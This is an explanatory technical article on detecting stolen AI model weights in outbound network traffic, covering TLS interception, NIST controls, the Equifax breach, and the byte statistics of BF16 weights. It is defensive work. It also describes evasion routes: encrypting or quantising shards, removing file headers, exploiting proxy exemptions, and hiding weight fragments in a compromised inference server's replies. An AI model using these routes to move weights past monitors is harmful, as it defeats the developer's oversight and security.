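# Detecting AI Model Weights in Outbound Network Traffic

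## What outbound inspection is and what it has to catch

Outbound inspection means examining data as it leaves a protected network, to find material that should stay inside. Companies have long done this for customer records and source code, usually with data loss prevention (DLP) products, which report or block the sensitive data they find. AI developers now also need to guard model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model.

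Those numbers are expensive to produce. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. A thief who steals the weights avoids that expense and, by RAND's account, needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. The computing power costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The architecture is the arrangement of layers into which the numbers fit, and an expert might infer it from the weights themselves.

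An intruder who reaches the weights inside the developer's network could run the model on the developer's own machines, but the developer can watch that use and cut it off. To use the model without restriction, the intruder needs a copy somewhere else. An engineer can memorize an architecture, as RAND points out, but nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. Someone might carry the weights out on a disk, which network inspection can't detect. Otherwise, the weights have to leave over the network as outbound traffic, also called egress.

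RAND says the size of the weights helps the defender, since a theft of terabytes is easier to monitor or prevent than a theft of kilobytes. But a commercial model has to stay online for its customers, so the developer cannot take it offline to protect it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that inference providers, the companies that run models for users, often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. On a network like that, a stolen model amounts to some days' worth of ordinary traffic, which is a lot but could still be hidden.

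### One model, four files

On disk, weights are long, named arrays of numbers. Developers usually split large models into several files, or shards. Hugging Face's *Instantiate a big model* explains that Transformers, a widely used open-source library for loading and saving models, automatically splits any model above 10 GB and writes an index that maps each named array to its shard. The guide's example, a model of about seven billion parameters (here, weights), is split into six files. The guide gives a default limit of 5 GB per shard, but version 5 of the library raised it to 50 GB.

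Take an imaginary model with one trillion parameters, stored in BF16, a common format that spends 16 bits, or 2 bytes, on each number. Then

$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ TB},$$

which makes 400 shards of 5 GB. Real models of this kind look similar. Hugging Face also runs a site where developers publish models, and a copy there of Ling-1T, an openly released model with one trillion parameters, comes in 155 shards. The early ones run from about 8.6 to 17.2 GB, which puts the whole at roughly 2 TB.

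A thief can change the form of the weights before sending them. Four copies of the imaginary model cover the main possibilities and make a fair test for any detector.

| Test file | Bits per weight | Size | Shards of 5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BF16 | 16 | 2 TB | 400 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | about 4 | about 0.5 TB | about 100 |
| Losslessly compressed | about 10.4 | about 1.3 TB | about 260 |
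| Encrypted | 16 | 2 TB | 400 |

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits and loses some precision. The original values can't be recovered, but the model still runs, often nearly as well. A 4-bit file may be a thief's attempt to disguise a model, but some developers publish their models in that form to begin with. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is natively 4-bit, as the software developer Willison (2025) reported in *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, also has a trillion parameters and took up 958.52 GB according to Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, or just under one byte per weight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 TB according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, or about 4.5 bits per weight. Its file is smaller than the imaginary model's 2 TB even though it has nearly three times as many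 parameters, so the 2 TB figure is convenient for calculation but can't serve as a signature for detection.

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, lets the receiver recover every bit exactly. It shrinks BF16 weights by about a third because some of the 16 bits in each number are quite predictable. Encryption turns the file into ciphertext, which is about as long as the original and looks random to anyone without the key.

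The encryption on the fourth test file is separate from the encryption on the connection that carries it. Most internet traffic travels under TLS, a protocol that encrypts whatever passes between two machines. A company can arrange to decrypt TLS at a point inside its own network (TLS interception), which lets it read the first three test files. It still can't read the fourth, because the thief encrypted that file before sending it, with a key the company has never had, so decrypting TLS reveals only more ciphertext.

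### Entropy

"Looks random" needs a measure, and the usual one is entropy, the average information per symbol. For a file, the symbols are normally bytes, each of which can take 256 values. If $p_i$ is the share of bytes in the file that have the value $i$, the entropy in bits per byte is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

When all 256 values are equally common, every $p_i$ is 1/256, every logarithm is −8, and $H$ is 8, the maximum. If half the bytes in a file are zeros and the other half are spread evenly over 128 other values, each of those values has a share of 1/256. The zeros contribute ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits and the rest contribute 128 × (1/256) × 8 = 4 bits, so the entropy is 4.5 bits per byte. An ideal compressor working one byte at a time could shrink this file to 4.5/8, or 56%, of its length.

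A file can be compressed because its entropy is below the maximum, and the output of a good compressor has an entropy close to 8 bits per byte. Good ciphertext is also close to 8. However, the formula counts how often each byte value occurs and ignores the order, so a file that repeatedly counts from 0 to 255 scores exactly 8 even though each byte is easy to predict from the one before.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

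A detector's detection rate is the share of thefts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent transfers it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that flags every transfer will catch every theft. Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more thefts generally causes more false alarms.

It also matters what counts as one transfer. Suppose a detector recognises any given shard only 1% of the time. If its misses were independent, its chance of catching at least one of 400 shards would be $1 - 0.99^{400}$, or about 98%. For the 100 shards of the 4-bit file, it would be about 63%. These figures are probably too high, because a thief will tend to treat every shard the same way, and a method that cannot recognise one encrypted shard will miss all 400. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up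 over innocent traffic, since a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 alarms a day on a network that makes a million outbound transfers a day.

### Four questions about a transfer

A defender can ask four rather different things about data on its way out, and they call for different information.

- Does this look like weights? Trained weights have statistical regularities that most other files lack. The defender needs no copy of the particular model, but does need to read the bytes.
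- Is this our file? The developer computes fingerprints, short values derived from its own weights, and looks for the same values in traffic. An innocent file will almost never match. A stolen one matches only if the thief has left the relevant bytes alone.
- Is this too much data? Here flow records are enough: log entries that give the endpoints, times and byte counts of a connection without its contents. Encryption makes little difference to the answer. What the machine normally sends makes a great deal of difference.
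- Is this what it claims to be? A file labelled as video should decode as video. A chatbot's answer should be one that the model would actually have given, and the developer can test that with a replay check, which means recomputing the answer on a trusted machine and comparing it with what went out.

Recognising data that looks like weights and matching fingerprints are both forms of content inspection because they depend on what a transfer contains. Judging by volume is attractive mainly because it doesn't require the content. Whether checking a claim requires the content depends on the claim.

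### Where inspection sits, and who is sending

There are three usual places to inspect outbound traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers all three under control SC-7, "Boundary Protection", in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*.

Outbound data can be inspected at three points. The nearest to the data is the host, the machine that sends it. Software there can inspect a file before it is encrypted, which is why DLP products often put an agent, a small monitoring program, on each computer, though NIST's entry on host-based protection mentions only firewalls as an example. Further out is the proxy, a server that makes outside connections on behalf of the machines behind it. It can log sessions and block particular sites, and NIST notes that web content filters are among the most common kinds.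 Furthest out is the network boundary, where a firewall can see all passing traffic, though most of it is encrypted with TLS. All of this assumes that traffic has no other way out, so the basic text of SC-7 allows connections to outside networks only through managed interfaces. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* reproduces that text for companies that sell cloud services to the US government.

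How useful it is to inspect at each place depends on the sender. A careless employee might copy a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) to a personal cloud account to work on it at home. They aren't trying to hide anything, so the file leaves in the same form it had on disk, from a company laptop with its monitoring agent running. Almost any of the methods has a chance of detecting this transfer.

A malicious insider has legitimate access too, but knows roughly what the company looks for and has time to prepare. Quantising, compressing or encrypting a file takes only ordinary software and little skill. However, the insider may not have full control over the machine. If they cannot switch off the monitoring agent on the host, it may still record them opening the weight files and running the encryption, even when the traffic looks like random data at the proxy and the network boundary.

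An intruder who controls the sending machine also controls what its monitoring agent reports, so inspection has to happen on another machine. Rinberg and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who has taken over an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies to users. The destination doesn't reveal the theft either, because the server normally sends data to unknown users. An insider with full administrative rights over the server poses the same problem.

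Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. One that lasts days or weeks gives an incident team time to respond. A leak over months or years may take so long that the model has lost its value by the end. In their example of a fast theft, 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For the 2 TB file, that is 200 MB per server, about the size of a short video. They also argue that with any working detector in place, a thief must either risk getting caught or slow down to a rate that the detector will miss. That seems right, and it means that a detector can be useful without ever catching anyone, provided the rate it misses is low enough.

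### What the NIST catalogue lists

NIST devotes one entry to the problem as a whole. SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is an optional addition to SC-7, and guidance for SL5, the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed for AI developers, builds on it. In release 5.1 of the catalogue its requirement has two parts: the organisation must prevent the exfiltration of information, and it must conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency that it sets for itself. The entry covers accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. The techniques come in the accompanying discussion, as options:

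- enforcing strict adherence to protocol formats
- monitoring for beaconing, the regular signals that a compromised machine sends to its controller, and watching for call-backs to command and control centres
- disconnecting external network interfaces except when someone explicitly needs them
- analysing traffic profiles for departures from the expected volume and types of traffic
- penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to get data out
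- monitoring for steganography, the hiding of data inside innocent-looking messages
- taking packet headers apart and reassembling them
- using data loss prevention tools

The list clearly covers three of the four questions. Traffic profile analysis measures volume, format enforcement and the search for steganography check whether traffic is disguised as something else, and DLP tools commonly match outgoing files against known ones. It is less clear whether anything on the list would recognise weights by how the data looks, since that depends on what the DLP tool can do. Several of the other items look for signs of the intruder or close the way out, rather than trying to recognise stolen data.

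The list gives no thresholds or detection rates and doesn't specifically address model weights or very large files. A company could formally meet the requirement with a DLP product tuned to credit card numbers. The testing clause is probably the more useful part for an AI developer, who could send shards of all four test files through its own boundary and count the alarms. NIST names two kinds of device for enforcing formats, deep packet inspection firewalls and gateways for XML, a text format for structured data. Both inspect the application data inside a connection, so they can't check it where TLS hides it.

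## Reading encrypted connections through TLS interception

A firewall at the network boundary can copy every packet of a stolen shard, but the packets reveal almost nothing about its contents because TLS encrypts the data from the sending machine to the receiving one. The client (the machine that opens the connection) and the server (the one that answers) first exchange a few messages, called a handshake, which leaves both with the same secret keys. Anyone monitoring the network can see the whole exchange but can't work out the keys from it.

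The usual method is Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both sides know a large prime number $p$ and a base number $g$, neither of them secret. The client picks a random secret $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $g^a$ by $p$. The server picks its own secret $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same result:

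$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \equiv g^{ab} \pmod p .$$

An observer sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ but neither exponent, and no published method can compute $g^{ab}$ from those two numbers in a practical time on an ordinary computer. Most modern connections use a version based on elliptic curves, which leaves the observer with the same problem. The client and server then use the shared number to derive the session keys that encrypt the data.

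On its own, this exchange would let an impostor sit between the two sides and run a separate exchange with each. The server therefore signs its part of the handshake with a private key and sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority (CA) vouches that the matching public key belongs to a particular domain name. Every device keeps a list of the authorities it trusts and rejects any certificate that doesn't trace back to one of them.

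An observer of an encrypted connection can still see the addresses, the timing and usually the server name, and can closely estimate how much data was sent. TLS 1.3, the current version, splits data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and typically adds 22 bytes to each. A 5 GB shard is split into about 305,000 records and grows by less than 7 MB, or 0.13%. The four test files still differ in size after encryption, but their encrypted bytes look equally random.

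### How an intercepting proxy works

To read the contents of an encrypted connection, a company has to impersonate the server at the other end, and it configures its own devices to accept the impersonation. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes the design that most interception products share (HTTPS is web traffic carried over TLS). Suppose an employee uploads a shard of a model's weights from a company laptop to a personal cloud storage account.

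1. Well before this, the company creates its own certificate authority and adds it to the trusted list on every device it manages. Those devices will now accept any certificate that the company's authority signs, for any site.
2. The laptop tries to connect to the storage site. The connection has to pass through the company's proxy, which answers in the site's place.
3. The proxy generates a substitute certificate for the site's domain name and signs it with the company's authority. The laptop finds that authority on its trusted list and completes the handshake. There is now a TLS session between the laptop and the proxy.
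4. The proxy opens a second TLS session, with different keys, to the real storage site. It is now the proxy's job to check the site's real certificate, since the laptop never sees it.
5. The proxy decrypts what arrives from the laptop and hands the plain bytes to inspection software such as a DLP product. If the software raises no objection, the proxy encrypts the bytes again with the second session's keys and sends them on.

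The employee is unlikely to notice the interception without checking who signed the certificate. The storage site is more likely to notice, because each browser starts a TLS handshake in a characteristic way and a proxy usually starts one differently. The site can compare the handshake with the browser named in the web request. *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, by Fisher and Valenta, reports that Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for many websites, has released an open-source library for this comparison. A company should probably assume that a thief who runs the receiving server can also detect the proxy.

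### What TLS 1.3 changed

Many companies used to read TLS traffic without a proxy. In older versions of TLS, the client could choose the secret itself, encrypt it with the server's public key using RSA, a widely used encryption method, and send it to the server. The server's private key stayed the same for months or years. A company that owned the server could copy this key to a monitoring device, which could then decrypt every session from a recording of the packets. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3* (2024), a draft guide, notes that such a copy exposes past, present and future traffic for as long as the key is in use.

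This method made monitoring easy, but it also let anyone who stole the key decrypt the traffic. TLS 1.3, which became a standard in 2018, dropped it. Pomcor's *Protocol-Level Details of the TLS 1.3 Visibility Solution* (2020) lists the removed options as RSA key exchange and the forms of Diffie-Hellman in which the server reuses one fixed secret. TLS 1.3 kept ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, in which both sides normally pick new secrets for each connection and then discard them. The server's long-term key now only signs the handshake, so someone who steals it later can't decrypt old recordings. This property is called forward secrecy, and it also prevents a monitoring device with a copy of the key from decrypting them.

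Forward secrecy was optional in TLS 1.2. According to NIST's draft, companies can either stay on TLS 1.2 without it or move to TLS 1.3 and find another way to see their traffic. The intercepting proxy works with either version because it takes part in both handshakes and so has both sets of keys. *Passive Inspection of TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, from Garland Technology, a company that sells network monitoring equipment, likewise states that a device in the path of the traffic can still decrypt it, while one that only receives copies of the packets cannot.

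The change has a limited effect on detecting weight theft, because a copied key only ever decrypted connections to servers that the developer owned. When an employee uploads a shard to a cloud storage site, the private key belongs to the storage company, and the developer never had it under any version of TLS. What the developer loses is the ability to read connections that come in from outside and carry data out in the replies. Those include the route that Rinberg and colleagues worry about, in which a compromised inference server hides weights in its answers to users.

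### The approaches in NIST SP 1800-37

NIST published the final version of its guide, SP 1800-37, in September 2025. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) wrote it with staff from security vendors and two large banks, and built working examples in a laboratory. The guide offers three approaches, which NIST's *Build Implementation* describes step by step.

The approach closest to the old practice uses bounded-lifetime Diffie-Hellman keys. A central key manager generates the server's secret $b$ in advance and sends it to both the server and a decryption device. The server uses this $b$ for every connection during a set period, then switches to the next one. A network tap copies the encrypted packets to the decryption device without altering the original traffic. The device reads $g^a$ from the handshake, raises it to the power $b$, and derives the session keys from the result. Anyone who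 steals one value of $b$ can read all of that server's sessions for the period, so a company has a reason to keep the period short. NIST notes that the keys count as ephemeral under the TLS 1.3 standard but as static under one of NIST's own standards.

A company can instead leave the handshake alone and export the session keys. An agent on the server captures each key as the server negotiates it and sends it to the decryption device, along with a random number that the client sent unencrypted at the start of the handshake. The device uses that number to match the key to the right packets. This works with any version of TLS and any cipher, and NIST says that it preserves forward secrecy. However, every connection produces another key, so the store of keys can grow very large on a busy network.

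The remaining approach, "break and inspect", puts a middlebox (a device in the path between client and server) in front of the server. The middlebox creates two TLS sessions, much as the outbound proxy does, but it needs no substitute certificate because the company owns the server and can load the real certificate and private key into the middlebox. NIST built this twice, with products from F5 and Mira Security.

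Bounded-lifetime keys and exported keys also allow decryption after the fact. The company stores the encrypted packets and the keys separately, and decrypts a recording only when it has a reason to. (For the middlebox, NIST's web pages report only a demonstration of live decryption.) This could be quite useful to an AI developer, because an incident team that learns of a theft in March could go back and read February's traffic. A network that sends out 500 GB a day would fill 45 TB in 90 days, which is an affordable amount of storage. However, the archive of keys becomes a target for attackers. In NIST's examples, the keys are stored encrypted under a master key that a tamper-resistant hardware module manages, and they move only over a dedicated network.

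All three approaches concern traffic to a company's own application servers. NIST's project page, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, restricts the techniques to information exchanges within enterprise environments. A developer could adapt them to the inference servers it controls, but it still needs the intercepting proxy for connections that machines inside its network open to someone else's server.

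These methods are less reliable against weight theft than in ordinary troubleshooting, because an intruder with full control of a server could interfere with the agent that reports session keys or with the software that uses the assigned $b$. Decryption would then fail, which is a good alarm if the company treats every session it can't decrypt as suspect. The middlebox largely avoids this problem because it is a separate machine with its own keys.

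### What interception misses

Companies rarely decrypt all their traffic. They commonly exempt banking and health sites to protect employees' privacy, as well as services that stop working behind a proxy. They may also be tempted to exempt large, trusted transfers, which take up much of the proxy's capacity. This last exemption is the most dangerous for an AI developer, which may routinely move terabytes to a cloud provider. A thief can rent storage from the same provider, and an exemption for the provider's whole domain would also cover the thief's account.

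Some programs refuse the substitute certificate because they use pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or key for their server, whatever the device's trusted list contains. Durumeric and colleagues found that pinning did not protect browsers from interception, contrary to common belief. Chrome, Firefox and Safari enforced pins only when a certificate led back to an authority that came with the browser or operating system, and skipped the check when it led back to an authority that an administrator had installed. Other applications, such as file-synchronisation programs, can be stricter, and the company then has to either block them or let their traffic through unread.

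A TLS proxy also can't decrypt traffic that uses other protocols. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines and copying files between them, has its own key exchange, as do many virtual private networks. Some web traffic now uses QUIC, which includes TLS 1.3 but carries it in a form that older inspection products don't handle. The sensible response is to block any outbound traffic the proxy can't read. This is realistic for a cluster that stores weights and needs few outside connections, but much harder for researchers' laptops.

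Even if a company closes all of these gaps, it will still have trouble with the encrypted test file. Write $W$ for the weights, $k$ for the thief's key and $s$ for the session key that the proxy shares with the sending machine. The thief first encrypts the file, producing $E_k(W)$, and TLS then encrypts the result, so that the bytes on the wire are

$$T = E_s\big(E_k(W)\big).$$

The proxy has $s$ and removes the outer layer:

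$$D_s(T) = E_k(W).$$

The inner layer stays on, because $k$ never passes through the proxy.

| Test file | What the wire shows | What the proxy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BF16 | 2 TB of ciphertext | The weights as 16-bit numbers |
| Quantised to 4 bits | About 0.5 TB of ciphertext | The weights as 4-bit values |
| Losslessly compressed | About 1.3 TB of ciphertext | A compressed file, which the right program can expand |
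| Encrypted | 2 TB of ciphertext | 2 TB of the thief's ciphertext |

Inspection software has nothing to recognise in the last row, but the proxy still reveals more than the encrypted connection did. It can read the web request around the data, which typically includes the full address, the account, the file's name and declared type, and its exact length. A run of 400 unreadable 5 GB uploads from a machine that has never sent anything similar should draw attention, even if nobody can tell what they contain. A company could also forbid encrypted uploads that it has no key for. NIST includes "Unexpected or Unauthorized Encryption" among the 13 test scenarios for SP 1800-37, although none of the scenario titles mentions data theft.

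### What interception costs

To relay the 2 TB file, the proxy has to decrypt all of it, inspect it, and encrypt it again. On a link of 10 gigabits per second the file takes about 27 minutes, and the proxy has to sustain 1.25 GB per second at every stage to avoid slowing the transfer down. Inspection is likely to be slower than decryption or encryption, because modern processors have built-in instructions for encryption. The processing work grows with the volume of data, which is why bulk transfers are the first candidates for exemption.

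Interception also concentrates sensitive data in the proxy, which handles passwords, access tokens and private messages unencrypted. A proxy in front of an inference server would handle every customer's conversations. The private key of the company's certificate authority is even more sensitive, because anyone who steals it can impersonate any website to every device that trusts the authority. An intruder may therefore gain more by taking over the proxy than by taking over the machine it monitors.

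The proxy's second session carries a subtler risk. A laptop that trusts the proxy relies on it to check the outside server, so if the proxy accepts a forged certificate or an obsolete cipher, the laptop still reports a secure connection. Durumeric and colleagues looked for interception by comparing handshakes with browser types in nearly eight billion connections over one week, at Mozilla's Firefox update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare. Between 4% and 11% of the connections showed interception, depending on the site. Of the intercepted connections that passed through middleboxes, 62% were less secure than the browser would have achieved alone, and 58% had severe weaknesses that could let an attacker intercept them later.

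The same researchers tested 12 corporate middleboxes in early 2016. With default settings, 11 exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe weaknesses such as failing to check certificates properly. Of 20 antivirus programs and other inspection products that run on users' own machines, 18 also reduced security.

The tests behind these figures took place about two years before TLS 1.3 became a standard, so they don't show whether a product on sale in 2026 validates certificates correctly. But the reason for the failures remains. Vendors of interception products have to maintain a second, complete implementation of TLS and keep it as current as browsers keep theirs, and several of the products in the study contained libraries that were years out of date. A company can check its own proxy by connecting through it to test sites with expired, forged and badly signed certificates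 and seeing which ones it accepts.

For an AI developer, whether TLS interception is worth its risks probably depends on which machines are behind the proxy. A server that stores weights has no reason to browse the web, so the developer can limit it to a short list of destinations. Intercepting its traffic exposes few passwords or private messages and guards the most valuable data. Intercepting every employee's browsing exposes far more private information and adds less protection for the weights.

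### The Equifax breach

The best-known failure of an inspection device happened at Equifax, one of the largest consumer credit agencies in the United States. It shows both how much interception can reveal and how it can stop working without anyone noticing. In 2017, thieves stole personal data on 148 million people from the company, nearly half the country's population.

The attackers got in through the Automated Consumer Interview System (ACIS), a public web portal where consumers disputed entries in their credit files. The portal's software had a publicly known flaw that Equifax had failed to patch. The intrusion began on 13 May 2017. From the portal, the attackers reached dozens of other databases, ran about 9,000 queries, and took the results out in small portions over ordinary encrypted web connections. Nobody at Equifax noticed for 76 days.

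Equifax had an "SSL visibility" appliance (SSL is the older name for TLS) in front of ACIS. It decrypted traffic in both directions so that the company's intrusion detection and prevention systems could read it. The appliance needed a valid certificate, but its certificate had expired on 31 January 2016, according to the congressional investigation quoted in a Stack Exchange question, *Chain of causality in Equifax breach (expired certificates disabling IPS capabilities)*. Keys still work after a certificate expires, so the expiry did not itself make decryption impossible, as the person asking the question noted. However, the appliance's default setting let traffic continue to ACIS after the certificate expired. The portal kept working, while the security systems behind the appliance received ciphertext that they couldn't analyse.

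Official accounts differ on how long this lasted. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts it at 19 months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. The figures differ partly because the committee counted up to the certificate's renewal and the GAO only up to the break-in, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. The intrusion began about fifteen and a half months after 31 January 2016, and the certificate was renewed about 18 months after that date. On either account, the device had been out of action for at least 10 months or so when the intrusion began.

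On 29 July 2017, Equifax staff finally installed a new certificate. According to House investigators, the staff almost immediately noticed suspicious traffic going to an internet address in China and blocked it. The next day they found more, involving a second address, and took the portal offline, which ended the theft. *Lack of Knowledge, Visibility Contributed to Equifax Breach*, published by the DLP vendor Digital Guardian, quotes the investigators' conclusion that with proper certificate management the company could have seen the traffic much earlier and might have prevented the breach or reduced the harm.

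This breach is close to an experiment because the attackers and the detection systems were the same before and after 29 July. Once those systems could read the traffic, the time to detection fell from more than two months to less than a day. However, this is a single case, and the attackers had little reason to disguise the data itself while TLS was hiding it. If they had encrypted each file first, the renewed certificate would have exposed their commands to the web server but not the records going out.

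An appliance that blocked traffic when its certificate expired would have shut down Equifax's portal in early 2016, and someone would presumably have renewed the certificate that day. Companies often let traffic pass uninspected instead, because an outage loses money immediately, while missing inspection does no harm until someone steals data. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates lapse, according to the House Oversight Committee, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. Calendar reminders are a weak safeguard for that many certificates. A more reliable check is to send a harmless marked file through the proxy every day and raise an alarm if the inspection software fails to report it. The exfiltration tests in NIST's SC-7(10) could take this form, and such a test would have revealed the fault at Equifax more than a year before the break-in.

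## How unencrypted weights differ from random data

Once a proxy has removed TLS, the inspection software has to identify the bytes. Unencrypted weights can be compressed, unlike random data. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) used Zstd, a standard compressor, to shrink data from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to 77.7% of its original size. Their own method for weights reached 66.4%. These results contradict the common expectation, described in the paper, that a file of weights has high entropy and will not compress because each parameter holds something unpredictable.

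A detector can look for the same regularity that a compressor uses. Research on compressing models is therefore a good source of measurements, although it wasn't designed to test detectors.

### File headers and tensor names

A weight file is easiest to recognize by its header. Many developers publish models as safetensors files, which start with an 8-byte number giving the length of the header. The header is readable text that lists every tensor (a named array of numbers) with its number format, shape and position in the file. A typical name is `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight`. Another common format, GGUF, is the format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF", followed by details of the model and a similar list of tensors.

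Inspection software can recognise either format from the first few hundred bytes, and files of other types will almost never match. Renaming the file from `.safetensors` to `.mp4` makes no difference, since the header is inside the file.

The header is a tiny part of the file, though. If a 5 GB shard leaves in 10 MB pieces, only one piece in 500 contains the header, and the rest start somewhere in the middle of a tensor. Ordinary upload software often splits large files this way, so most of the traffic can lack a header even when nobody is hiding anything. Someone who wants to hide the file can leave the header out or change the names, because the receiver needs only a short list of shapes to reassemble the tensors. A header check takes little compute and should catch most careless employees, but a detector for anyone else has to examine the weight values.

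### Where BF16 keeps its predictable bits

A BF16 number has 1 sign bit $s$, 8 exponent bits $e$ and 7 mantissa bits $m$, and its value is

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times 1.m ,$$

where $1.m$ is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. The exponent picks a range between two neighbouring powers of two, and the mantissa gives the position within that range.

The weight 0.01171875, for example, is $1.5 \times 2^{-7}$. Its sign bit is 0. Its exponent field is 127 − 7 = 120, or 01111000 in binary, and its mantissa is 1000000, since the first mantissa bit is worth one half. Together these make 00111100 01000000, or 3C 40 in hexadecimal. Weight files normally store the low byte first, so the file contains 40 3C. The high byte holds the sign and the first seven bits of the exponent, and the low byte holds the exponent's last bit and the mantissa.

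The sign and mantissa look random. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth et al., 2026) measured close to 1 bit of entropy in the sign and about 6.97 bits in the 7-bit mantissa. The exponent is much less random. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui et al., 2025) found about 2.6 bits of entropy in its 8 bits, with only about 40 of the 256 possible values occurring. *NeuralZip* reported somewhat higher exponent entropy, from 2.69 to 3.35 bits depending on the model, so 2.6 bits is typical but not constant.

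The most common exponents are also usually consecutive. *ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights and the seven most common covered more than 95%. Across 3,875 weight matrices from four model families, the seven most common exponents were consecutive in 99.6% of the matrices, and a window of seven consecutive exponents covered 97.1% of the weights on average. In random data, any such window would cover 7/256, or 2.7%.

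A crude detector could therefore read 20 values and count how many fall in the window of seven exponents that holds the most. The count will usually be 19 or 20 for weights and far lower for random data.

### Why the exponents cluster

The numbers that a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution produces behave in almost the same way, and they are easier to analyse than real weights. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculated what happens when Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1 are rounded to BF16. The shares of the main exponents follow from the standard Gaussian tables:

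| Size of the number, ignoring its sign | Share of values |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 4.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 27.2% |
| 1/2 to 1 | 30.0% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 18.6% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 9.8% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 5.0% |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 2.5% |

These seven exponents cover 97.5% of the values, very close to the 97.1% that Fan and colleagues measured in real models.

Each range is half as wide as the one above it. A bell curve is nearly flat close to zero, so a range half as wide contains about half as many numbers, and the shares keep halving towards the bottom of the table. At the top, the curve drops away, and numbers above 4 are very rare. Zhu and colleagues prove that the shares fall at least exponentially on both sides for a broad class of distributions, whose density must not rise too steeply near zero and must fall at least as fast as a power law for large numbers.

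The exponent of a Gaussian number has an entropy of 2.545 bits. The sign and mantissa add 7.92 bits once the exponent is known, slightly less than the full 8 because numbers are a little more common at the lower end of each range. The total is

$$2.545 + 7.919 \approx 10.464 \text{ bits},$$

so a 16-bit number contains about 10.46 bits of information and 5.54 bits of redundancy. An ideal compressor would reduce the file to 65.4% of its size, and Hershcovitch and colleagues got Llama 3.1 down to 66.4%.

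Real weights are much smaller than 1, but this hardly affects the entropy of the exponent, because multiplying every number by the same constant shifts all the exponents by amounts that differ by at most one step. In Nemotron-H-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that the most common exponents were −7 and −8, which correspond to weights between about 0.004 and 0.016. The entropy of the exponent was 2.58 to 2.70 bits, almost the same as for the Gaussian.

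Another explanation ties the clustering to training. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that random noise in training updates pushes weights towards a family of heavy-tailed distributions, and that these have low-entropy exponents. That may well explain why real weights have more extreme values than a Gaussian does. But the clustering doesn't require training, because random numbers drawn from a bell curve have it too. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, its weights compressed just as well after two steps as after 3,350. A detector that finds this pattern has found BF16 numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, which could be the product of a $100 million training run or worthless.

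### Counting bytes by position

Most general inspection software works on bytes and doesn't parse exponents, but it can still find the pattern if it counts the bytes at odd and even positions separately.

The high byte contains the sign and the first seven bits of the exponent. Without the exponent's last bit, neighbouring ranges merge in pairs. Numbers from 1/2 to 2 share one value and make up 57.2% of the total. Those from 1/8 to 1/2 make up 28.3%, those from 1/32 to 1/8 make up 7.5%, those from 2 to 8 make up 4.6%, and everything smaller makes up about 2.5%. The entropy of these merged ranges is about 1.62 bits, and the sign adds 1 bit, so the high byte has about 2.62 bits of entropy. At some scales the ranges pair up differently and the figure is closer to 2.7. The low byte contains the exponent's last bit and the mantissa, and has about 7.97 bits of entropy.

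If the software counts all the bytes together, ignoring position, half of them are concentrated on a few values while the other half are spread almost evenly over all 256. The two most common high-byte values, one for positive and one for negative numbers, each make up about 14.5% of the mixed stream, and most other values make up about 0.2% each. The entropy of this distribution is about 6.2 bits per byte.

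| Bytes counted | Gaussian numbers in BF16 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| High bytes only | 2.6 bits | 8.0 bits |
| Low bytes only | 8.0 bits | 8.0 bits |
| All bytes together | 6.2 bits | 8.0 bits |

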